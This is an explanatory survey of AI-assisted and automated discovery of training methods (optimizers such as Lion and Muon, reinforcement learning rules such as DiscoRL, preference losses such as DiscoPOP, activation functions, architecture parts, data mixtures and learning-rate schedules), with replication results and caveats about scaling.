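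Lion keeps one running average per weight, whereas Adam keeps two. This saved enough memory to train one image model on 8 chips instead of 16. Chen and colleagues also reported large savings in training time on images, and Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The benefit was smaller for language models. Lion was up to twice as fast as AdamW on a model with 731 million weights, but models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights predicted text no better at any point in training with Lion than with Adafactor, though those trained with Lion scored slightly higher on a set of language tests.

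### Discovered optimizers against AdamW and Muon

AdamW has many settings, so comparisons can easily understate its performance. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW train a model of 100 million weights up to twice as fast. Papers on many new optimizers had claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW, so some of those gains may have come from a badly tuned baseline. In their comparison of 11 optimizers, Wen and colleagues adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no further change helped.

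Under these conditions Lion roughly matched AdamW, running at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and found that Lion did poorly with small batches and much better with large ones. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, and the sign function turns a tiny, unreliable value into an update of the same size as a large one. On models with 720 million weights, the best two optimizers in their tests were AdEMAMix and MARS, both designed by people.

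The strongest human-designed rival in many other tests is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and keeps a running average of their gradients. It then uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication to adjust this average so that the update is about equally strong in every independent direction of the matrix. If the average were a 2 × 2 matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Muon would turn both diagonal entries into roughly 1. Lion instead equalizes the size of the change to each individual weight, rather than to combinations of weights.

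Wen and colleagues found that Muon and similar optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. From fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

Other researchers dispute that the advantage has to shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the benefit of optimizers like Muon can disappear if the learning rate and weight decay are not adjusted correctly for model size. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), AdamW needed 1.55 times as much computing as Muon to reach the same loss, and the gap stayed almost constant over the range tested. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the developers of three very large models,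 Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, used Muon. This suggests that Muon is not worse than AdamW at such sizes, although the developers' choice is not a controlled comparison.

The faster optimizer also depends on whether speed is measured by data or by time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison in which both saw the same amount of data. On language models, AdamW was ahead when the researchers measured time instead, because Muon's own calculations took over half of the training time. The tests used small models and a basic version of Muon. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good implementation kept the extra time per step below 10%.

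Learned neural-network optimizers now take much less compute to meta-train. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained one in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks that involved classifying 8 × 8-pixel images. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times as large as its meta-training tasks, and did better than both AdamW and VeLO. The margin over AdamW is uncertain because the highest learning rate in their usual range was 0.001, while Wen and colleagues found 0.008 best for AdamW on a model with 130 million weights. The models and data differed, but a higher rate might have helped AdamW in *Celo2* too.

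A variant of Celo2 almost tied with Muon on a language model with 124 million weights, reaching a final loss of 3.3559 compared with Muon's 3.3564. The two optimizers differed only in the input to Muon's equalizing step, which was a running average for Muon and the output of a learned network for Celo2. Learning therefore added very little to a human invention in this comparison. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved on Celo2 with a longer form of meta-training. Its optimizer beat AdamW on every task, but Muon still had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion weights.

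Developers of leading language models have not reported using an AI-discovered optimizer. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the optimizers used to train the 28 highest-scoring language models of the time. Every optimizer that developers had disclosed was a version of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

### What a reinforcement learning rule has to decide

Reinforcement learning needs more than an optimizer, because an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, receives rewards but is not told which action was right. A reward may also arrive long after the action that earned it. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Most algorithms also make the agent predict a value, the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

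Suppose an agent predicts a value of 5, takes an action, receives 1 point and then predicts a value of 6. If rewards lose 10% of their worth for each step of delay, a better estimate of the original value is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. A typical rule moves the old prediction from 5 towards 6.4. Using a later prediction to correct an earlier one is called "bootstrapping". The rule also makes the action more likely, since the result was better than expected.

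The update rule must determine what the agent predicts, what target each prediction should move towards and how the policy should change. An optimizer such as Adam then adjusts the agent's weights to fit those targets. Some researchers keep the usual predictions and search only for a better loss formula.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) let meta-learning determine the predictions as well. In its method, the learned policy gradient, the agent produces extra outputs with no fixed meaning, and a neural network learns how to use them. The network developed its own form of bootstrapping. It learned only from toy problems, such as finding objects on a small grid, yet it could train agents with some success on the very different task of playing Atari video games. It did not outperform existing methods on Atari.

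### DiscoRL

Google DeepMind used the same approach at a much larger scale to produce DiscoRL, published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). A population of agents, each playing in its own environment, shares one "meta-network". This network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The meta-network starts out random, so its first targets are useless. The agents still update themselves using these targets. The system then measures how well they play and works backwards through the updates to find how to improve the meta-network. Once discovery ends, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents from scratch.

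The team found one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections: ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks, including some that were not used in training. It also improved as the number and variety of training games increased. Because the training set for Disco103 included ProcGen, only Disco57's results on ProcGen measure transfer to unseen games.

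The agents' new predictions carried useful information about upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the agents' future choices would be, neither of which is a standard value.

Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, which is about 123,000 core-hours, or 170 core-months. VeLO's total was far higher, though the two teams may have counted chips differently. Google DeepMind released Disco103 and its code, so outsiders can use the rule without repeating the discovery process.

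### Independent tests of DiscoRL

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, reimplemented Disco103 in another programming framework and confirmed that it gave nearly the same numbers as the original. The rule's results on small tasks were mixed. In a continuous game of catching a bouncing ball, it scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect play, compared with 0.77 for DQN, a standard human-designed method from the 2010s. In a tracking task, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.96 for DQN.

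Luo also studied the memory that the meta-network keeps while it trains an agent. With this memory, agents learned a catching game when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, the agents learned only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The rule apparently uses the memory to adapt to small rewards, much as Adam adapts to small gradients.

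After Luo reversed the controls of the catching game, DQN recovered slightly faster than Disco103 when both methods stored the same amount of past experience to learn from. Disco103 had recovered faster in an earlier comparison because the amounts differed.

Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested Disco103 on six well-known tasks and also repeated the discovery process on a small scale. This produced a new rule, GREMLIN, which was trained on 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks. The table shows each method's average score across five agents; higher is better.

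| Task | Disco103 | DQN | GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 | 47 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 | 178 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 | 189 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest was smaller than the variation between agents. This result is weaker than the original, even though Disco103 was trained on Atari games and the last four tasks are Atari games. But Gaspard used small agents that received a short list of numbers instead of images, and trained them for only 4 million steps. The tests therefore show that Disco103 is not always the best choice outside the conditions it was trained in, but they do not contradict its results with large agents.

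GREMLIN used about 616 GPU-hours. It outperformed its untrained version on all 26 games in Gaspard's tests, which supports the claim that the discovery process works. No outside group has reported repeating it at the original scale.

### How far the rules transfer

A rule can transfer to a new setting in the weak sense that it still works there, or in the stronger sense that it still beats the alternatives. Lion still works at 7.5 billion weights, but controlled comparisons give little reason to prefer it to AdamW for language models. VeLO failed to work on some large models, while Celo2 worked at 1.3 billion weights with a tiny fraction of VeLO's meta-training.

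Celo2's success suggests that giving an optimizer less to learn can help more than giving it more practice. VeLO's network set both the direction and the size of each step, and the right size depends heavily on the model. Celo2 lets the user set the learning rate and rescales every update to a standard size. In tests on a language model with 30 million weights, a simplified Celo2 reached a loss of 3.81 with this rescaling and 3.96 without it. Leaving out random changes to the scale of the practice networks had a larger effect, raising the loss to 4.42. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports that its optimizer similarly generalized beyond its practice tasks, in this case to longer runs. It had practised on runs of 160 steps and worked in language-model runs of 100,000.

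Variety seems to matter more in reinforcement learning. On four artificial games outside its training set, GREMLIN closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, but it did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. Its training games gave a reward at every step and always ended after 128 steps, so they provided little experience of pursuing distant goals. Gaspard names too little variety and too little training as possible causes, and one small experiment cannot separate their effects. DiscoRL improved when trained on more games, which suggests that variety matters, but those games also provided more experience.

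*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) advises testing discovered optimizers at several model sizes and training lengths, because small search tasks may not resemble the final one. Even these tests may not be enough. Wen and colleagues carefully tested Muon at four sizes, but their forecast for 7 billion weights is hard to reconcile with its later use in much larger models. The bottleneck view is right that, for optimizers, the most informative test is often the large training run itself.

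## Loss functions, activation functions and architecture parts found by search

An optimizer reduces the error that the training program measures in a given network. Researchers have also searched for better ways to measure that error and better parts for the network. The most successful of these searches found a formula that people had already proposed and that many well-known language models now use. The evidence for most other discoveries comes only from small models or from their developers' own tests.

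### Losses for labelled examples

A loss function is the formula that measures a network's error. The standard choice for classifying images is cross-entropy, which equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is 2.30 when p is 0.1, 0.36 when p is 0.7 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a higher p always lowers the loss.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, used genetic programming to search for alternative loss functions. Each candidate was a tree that combined the true label, the network's prediction and the numbers 1 and −1 through operations such as division and logarithms. They used each candidate to train a small network for 2,000 steps on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and scored the candidate by the network's accuracy on separate images.

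The most notable result, the Baikal loss, penalizes too much confidence. With two classes and a constant factor left out, it is

−log p + 1/p − log(1 − p).

The Baikal loss is 3.39 when the network gives the right answer a probability of p = 0.5, falls to its minimum of 2.99 near p = 0.71 and rises to 5.63 at p = 0.99. A network that is 99% sure of the right answer therefore has a higher loss than one that is undecided. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen think this keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. Baikal's advantage grew when they trained on fewer images, which supports their explanation.

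Average test accuracy on MNIST was 98.99% with cross-entropy, 99.33% with Baikal and 99.47% after a second search tuned Baikal's constants. Baikal also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, especially in short runs. But the networks were deliberately simple, and on MNIST all three losses used the same learning rate. The tuned constants multiply the two parts of the loss by about 2.7 and 5, which enlarges each training step much as a higher learning rate would. Some of the tuned version's faster training may therefore not come from the shape of the loss. An existing human-designed penalty on confident predictions also gave a nearly identical spread of outputs, so the idea was not entirely new.

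### Losses for preferences

Cross-entropy needs a single correct answer, but a request such as "write a polite reply" has many. Developers of language models therefore collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which response in each pair people prefer. An older method trains a separate model to predict these preferences and uses its predictions as rewards for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs directly.

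DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version. For each response, it takes the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the copy's. The difference between this figure for the preferred response and for the rejected one is ρ. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, ρ is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. The loss is

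log(1 + exp(−βρ)),

which falls as ρ rises. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Researchers had already proposed other formulas by hand, such as max(0, 1 − βρ), which stops changing once βρ reaches 1.

### DiscoPOP

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 propose new loss functions. They gave it the code and scores of several existing losses, and it wrote another. If the new code failed a few automatic checks, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. The team used each valid loss in place of DPO in the last stage of training a chat model with 7 billion weights. They then scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of short conversations in which GPT-4 grades the model's answers out of 10. GPT-4 received this score before making its next proposal.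 The team tested about 100 losses this way.

In a trial on image classification, GPT-4 first suggested cross-entropy with softened labels, then a squared error, and then a combination of the two that did better than either. The best losses still worked in training runs 20 times as long as those used in the search.

The preference loss that the team named DiscoPOP mixes DPO's formula with an exponential:

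(1 − s) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s × exp(−βρ), where s = sigmoid(βρ/0.05).

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the exponential takes over as ρ increases. The table gives both losses for β = 0.05, the value used in the search.

| ρ | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| DiscoPOP | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

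Training starts at ρ = 0 and moves towards a lower loss. With DPO, this always means raising ρ. With DiscoPOP, the loss falls as ρ drops just below 0, so training on a pair can begin by making the rejected response more likely, and can get stuck in the dip near ρ = −2. Lu and colleagues noticed this slope and suggested that it might help, for example by adding randomness.

DiscoPOP's gains were small. It scored 7.92 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.89 for DPO, and five other discovered losses scored higher. The team preferred DiscoPOP partly because it did well on other tasks, so those tasks are a less independent test of it. One was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The DiscoPOP model won 13.2% of these comparisons and the team's DPO model won 11.2%. After a correction for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, the figures were 14.8% and 12.8%, but a publicly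 released DPO version of the same model scored 14.7%. DiscoPOP was slightly behind DPO at summarizing forum posts. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score did worse than DPO on both tasks.

The most serious flaw appeared when the team varied β while training a small model to write positive film reviews. DiscoPOP matched or beat DPO at moderate values. At β = 0.01, however, it got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and training collapsed at 2.5 and above. The search had tested losses only at β = 0.05, so it could not reject one that failed at other values.

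### After DiscoPOP

Later searches tested candidate losses in different settings. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes losses that were found on simulated robots and then applied to language models. In *AutoPref* (2026), a language model writes preference losses for networks that solve combinatorial problems, and short training runs reduce the compute needed to score them.

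A better preference loss may not improve results much. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, with five training runs each, and finds none significantly better than plain DPO. The choice of loss changed results by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the general training method and 50 for the size of the model. Confirming a lead as small as DiscoPOP's would take many runs.

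Training settings can matter as much as the loss formula. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that DPO's results depend strongly on β and the learning rate, and that the best values for one data set don't carry over to another. Lu and colleagues trained every candidate with the settings of an existing DPO recipe, which may have put the new losses at a disadvantage.

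In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for reinforcement learning methods that improve a language model's mathematics. They started from GRPO, a common method in which the model answers each question several times and learns from how each answer compares with the others. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed 63 variants, and the evaluator used each to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. The best variant raised the weighted average score on six tests from 47.8 to 52.5.

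Of that 4.6-point gain, 3.3 points came from the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions. The model solved 13 of them at least once in 32 attempts, up from 8 (43.3% instead of 26.7%). The team chose the winner by the same average it reports, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

### Swish and its earlier inventors

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the total x through an activation function. This function must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. The usual choice in the 2010s was ReLU, which is max(0, x).

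Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built candidate activation functions from simple pieces such as sin(x), x² and multiplication. They tried every combination in small search spaces and used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to explore larger spaces of about a trillion possibilities. They tested each candidate in a small image network trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The function they chose, Swish, is x × sigmoid(βx), where β can be fixed or learned. With β = 1 it turns 3 into 2.86 and −1 into −0.27, so unlike ReLU it can output small negative values.

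The team then tested eight of the best functions from the search in three larger networks. Only Swish and one other matched or beat ReLU in all three. On a harder set of images, one of the eight reached 52.8% accuracy in a network where ReLU reached 74.2%. Swish improved accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another.

People had proposed nearly the same function as Swish before the search found it. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Ramachandran and colleagues note that its shape resembles Swish with β = 1.4. Eight months before the Swish paper, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed x × sigmoid(x) under the name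 SiLU. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, treats Swish as SiLU with an adjustable β. In the Swish team's own CIFAR-10 tests, fixing β at 1 worked at least as well as learning it. The search's main contribution was evidence that the function works in large image networks.

Swish reached language models through another human idea, a gated layer that Noam Shazeer described in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The layer calculates two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through Swish and multiplies the result by the other. The sum that goes through Swish acts as a gate. If it is −5, Swish turns it into −0.03 and almost nothing gets through, while 5 becomes 4.97. This combination, called SwiGLU, is now standard in many open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). SwiGLU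 fixes β at 1, so these models use exactly the SiLU formula.

### Parts for transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate attention with feed-forward blocks that process each position in the text separately. *Primer* (2021), by David So and colleagues, describes a search for a better transformer. Two changes produced most of the gain. One uses a filter three positions wide to mix information from neighbouring positions into attention. The other, which was more effective, squares the output of ReLU in the feed-forward blocks, so 3 becomes 9 and −3 still becomes 0. In the team's tests, squared ReLU also beat SwiGLU.

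Such results often fail to replicate. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports that most of the more than 40 proposed changes it tested in one shared codebase did not help. Its explanation is that many changes work only for certain tasks or depend on details of the code in which their inventors tested them.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes in models with 1.2 billion weights. The baseline used SwiGLU, and the score was average accuracy on 12 tests. Six changes appeared to help, but only two of the gains were statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. Squared ReLU's gain, from 48.3% to 48.8%, was not significant. It was also 0.9 percentage points ahead in a single run with 3 billion weights.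 These results are encouraging but not conclusive. NVIDIA has used squared ReLU in its Nemotron language models.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced Swish with GELU inside the gate and found no measurable difference. The gate therefore probably matters more to current models than Swish, the function that the search found.

### Searches run by language models

Language models can now propose whole designs and interpret the results. ASI-Arch, the system in Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, worked on linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each word, so the work only doubles.

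ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and produced 105 designs that its developers call state of the art. They report that the best design's improvement over DeltaNet, a human-designed baseline, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another human design. This ratio doesn't show the size of the gain, which may be small.

A later search needed only 63 evaluations and started from stronger human designs. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes the winner, Context-First DeltaNet, which adds a second memory to an existing design called GDN2. The new memory gives every query the same background information, while the original memory gives an answer specific to the query. When their joint prediction is wrong, the new memory adjusts first and the original then fits the remaining error. The developers retrained the design and its rivals at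 a size of about 1.3 billion weights and report that it remained effective. Many earlier searches tested transfer less well, though leading models are still far larger than this.

In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026), Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for activation functions that help a network handle unfamiliar data. Each candidate was put into a tiny network, which trained for 50 steps on a mathematical function over one range of inputs, such as 0 to 0.5, and was then tested on another, such as 0.5 to 1. Starting from ReLU, AlphaEvolve soon rediscovered known functions such as GELU and Swish. It then combined them with waves, and eventually wrote elaborate functions that used statistics from a whole batch of examples.

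The table compares error in these small tests with results in larger networks. The algorithm tasks involve carrying out procedures, such as sorting, on inputs four times as long as the longest training input.

| Function | Error in the small tests (× 10⁻³) | Score on algorithm tasks | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent (found) | 29.8 | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| GELUSine (found) | 54.7 | 86.7% | 74.5% |
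| GELU-Sinc (found) | 68.7 | 88.7% | 73.9% |
| GELU (human) | 78.8 | 87.4% | 74.5% |
| ReLU (human) | 93.1 | 86.2% | 73.5% |

Turbulent, which uses batch statistics, had by far the lowest error in the small tests but did worst in both larger ones. GELU-Sinc multiplies GELU by 1 + sin(πx)/(2πx), which adds a ripple that shrinks as x moves away from zero. It scored 1.3 points higher than GELU on the algorithm tasks and 0.6 lower on ImageNet. The larger tests covered images, algorithms and molecules but not language, so they give little reason to replace SwiGLU in language models.

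### Why small-scale winners fade

Luck is part of the explanation. When Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline three times from different random starting points, its score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. If a search tried 100 changes that made no difference, the luckiest would typically appear about 0.5 points better, as much as squared ReLU gained in a model with 1.2 billion weights. Training the winner again usually removes an advantage that came from luck.

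Some changes fail only in larger networks, so a search on small networks would miss the problem. HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that keep a network's signals at a steady size, was one of the two significant improvements at 1.2 billion weights. At 3 billion, with 28 layers instead of 24, all three training runs failed, probably because its arrangement lets the variation in the signals grow from layer to layer.

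A convenient score can also be a poor measure of performance. One change to attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy on the 12 tests by 16 percentage points. Similarly, Mahadik and colleagues found that the DPO settings with the lowest loss on held-out data were often not the best on benchmarks.

Small tests can also lead researchers to reject useful changes, because some changes may help only in very large models or with different settings. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune each change separately, and two changes that failed in their tests had worked in much larger models, according to the people who invented them. Small tests were still good at separating helpful changes from harmful ones. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline at that size too, but the one that had ranked first at 1.2 billion came sixth.

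## Training recipes, data mixtures and learning-rate schedules

A training recipe is the full set of choices that go into training a model. It includes the loss and activation functions, the size of the network, the sources of the training text and the share of each, the number of examples per step, the optimizer's settings and how the learning rate changes during the run. As with optimizers, scoring each candidate recipe means training a model. Training a large language model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a laboratory can make only a few full-scale attempts.

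Researchers compare recipes on small "proxy" models and use the best one to train a large model. For data mixtures, this assumes that if one mixture beats another on a small model, it will also do so on a large one, even though all the scores change. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) calls this assumption rank preservation. The ranking can change if a larger model needs less training on some data, or if short runs favour recipes that make fast early progress.

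The best values of some training settings change predictably with model size, so a formula can adjust them. One example is the batch size in nanochat, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models cheaply. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy had tuned it to about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step on a model with 12 layers, but a model with 26 layers did better with a million. He then replaced the fixed number with a formula based on the number of layers.

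### How DoReMi and RegMix choose a data mix

People used to decide mostly by judgement how much of a language model's training data should come from each source, such as web pages, books and computer code. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) sets these shares using only two small training runs. The first trains a reference model on the existing mix. The second trains another model of the same size, compares its loss with the reference model's on each source, and gives a larger share to sources where its loss is higher by the most. DoReMi compares losses because some text, such as a table of random numbers, is hard for any model to predict, so a high loss alone doesn't mean that more training on that text would help.

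Suppose web pages and code start with equal shares, and the new model's loss is higher than the reference model's by 0.1 on web pages and 0.5 on code. DoReMi multiplies the shares by e^0.1 and e^0.5 and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 40% web pages and 60% code. It repeats this at every step, then trains the large model with the average shares.

Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi using models with 280 million weights on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, then trained a model with 8 billion weights on the resulting mix. DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61%. The large model needed 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that the original mix gave after 200,000. The overall speedup was about 2.2 times after including the two small runs, which used 8% as much computing as a full run of the large model. On another collection, with eight sources, DoReMi's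 first mix did about as well as equal shares.

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models with 1 million weights, each on a different random mix of data. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss from each data source's share of the mix. The regression can score a million untried mixes in seconds, and the team averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. Together, the small runs took about 2% of the computing needed to train one model with a billion weights. Across 64 models of that larger size, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

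### A worked example with two sources

Take a model that learns only from web pages and code, and let c be the share of code. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, describe an earlier method that fits exponential curves to the losses from small runs. Suppose the fitted curves are:

- loss on web pages = 3 + exp(−3(1 − c))
- loss on code = 1 + 2exp(−10c)

| Share of code | 0% | 25% | 38% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
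|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on web pages | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.22 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Loss on code | 3.00 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average, small model | 3.02 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Average, large model | 3.02 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 2.24 | 2.50 |

The small model does best with about 38% code, even if nobody trained a model on that exact mix. A linear fit would miss this optimum because its lowest predicted loss is always at 0% or 100% code. RegMix's best version used decision trees, which can fit curves.

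The last row is for a larger model that needs only half as much code to learn the same amount, so the 10 in the formula becomes 20. For simplicity, everything else stays the same. The best share of code is now 24%, and a mix with 25% code works better than one with 50%, the reverse of the result for the small model.

### Do the mixes still help at larger scale?

Models with up to 7 billion weights did better on most tasks when trained on RegMix's mix than on The Pile's original mix. Liu and colleagues also tried training on web pages alone. Over 14 tasks, models with a billion weights scored an average of 45.1 with the original mix, 46.8 with either DoReMi's mix or web pages alone, and 47.3 with RegMix's. Someone who guessed that The Pile had too few web pages could therefore have achieved most of the gain without RegMix. The comparison may be unfair to DoReMi, because five of The Pile's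 sources were no longer available and DoReMi's shares had to be rescaled.

Equal shares are a harder baseline to beat. In *Aioli*, Chen and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on six combinations of sources, and none of the existing methods they tested consistently beat equal shares. The exponential and linear formulas behind these methods fitted the data well, but the methods often estimated the formulas' parameters badly. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.13 for equal shares, 3.30 for DoReMi and 4.51 for RegMix. In the paper's comparison of model sizes, RegMix did help, but less as models grew. Each paper also introduced its own method.

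The best data mixture seems to depend on model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with more factual text and less mathematics and code. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) says that tiny proxy models are inaccurate for mathematics and code because they are trained too little to learn either. Many companies therefore use mid-sized proxies, which takes much more compute.

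Transferring a data mixture is safer when the proxy model is closer in size to the target model. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture found with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned one in a model twice as large. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) improved on both RegMix and DoReMi in a one-billion-parameter model by changing the mixture during training, and it needed a quarter of the compute that RegMix uses for proxy models.

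Karpathy, who had not invented any of these methods, tested data produced by one of them in his nanochat project. He had already tried several other data sets, and each had made the results worse. In March 2026 a user suggested ClimbMix, which NVIDIA had built with an automated mixing method called CLIMB. With ClimbMix, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The new data is described in the project's log as "the big change", but the model was also slightly smaller. ClimbMix also differs from the old data in more than its proportions, so the mixing method may not explain all of the speedup.

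### Learning-rate schedules

Most training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, because an untrained network has large, erratic gradients and Adam's running averages are still based on little data. The rate later decays, since large steps speed up early learning but keep the network from settling on a good solution.

People designed the usual learning-rate schedules, including linear and cosine decay. Linear decay lowers the rate by the same amount at each step. Cosine decay sets it to ½(1 + cos(πt)) times its peak, where t is the fraction of the decay completed. A quarter of the way through, the rate is 75% of its peak with linear decay and 85% with cosine. At 90% of the way, it is 10% with linear decay and 2% with cosine.

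Automated search has mostly adjusted existing learning-rate schedules. The learned optimizer VeLO is an exception because it sets its own schedule, but it worked poorly on large models. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a language-model agent tuned a model with 81 million weights. According to the agent's notes, linear decay, which was already common, worked better than cosine, and ending at 2% of the peak rate worked better than ending at zero. Its best recipe decayed the rate over the last 66% of the run. The notes cover one short training task, so they are weak evidence for any other model.

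### Autoresearch

An agent can also change the schedule along with everything else in the training script. Karpathy released a simple system for this, autoresearch, in March 2026. A coding agent edits one file of about 630 lines, trains a small model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. It can run about 12 experiments an hour. Because every run trains for the same time, changes of any kind can be compared, but only on the same hardware.

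Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Schmid writes in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that one of them corrected an oversight by Karpathy: the code normalized some of the values used in attention but had no multiplier to set their scale afterwards.

The agent had worked on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied its changes to a 24-layer model, the time to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Most of that came from training on 8% less data, which the better recipe made possible. The model's average test score also rose from 0.257 to 0.269, well above the required 0.2565, so the 11% may understate the improvement. Karpathy didn't shorten training further because the loss on unseen text was only slightly better than before.

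Other changes may depend on the five-minute limit. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents worked on the same task and kept seven improvements from about 75 experiments. The first halved the batch size, which allowed about twice as many steps in five minutes. It produced about two-thirds of the combined gain from the first three changes. The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* settled on a batch half that size, at 131,000 tokens. Karpathy's 26-layer model, which trained for hours, did best with a batch of about 1 million tokens.

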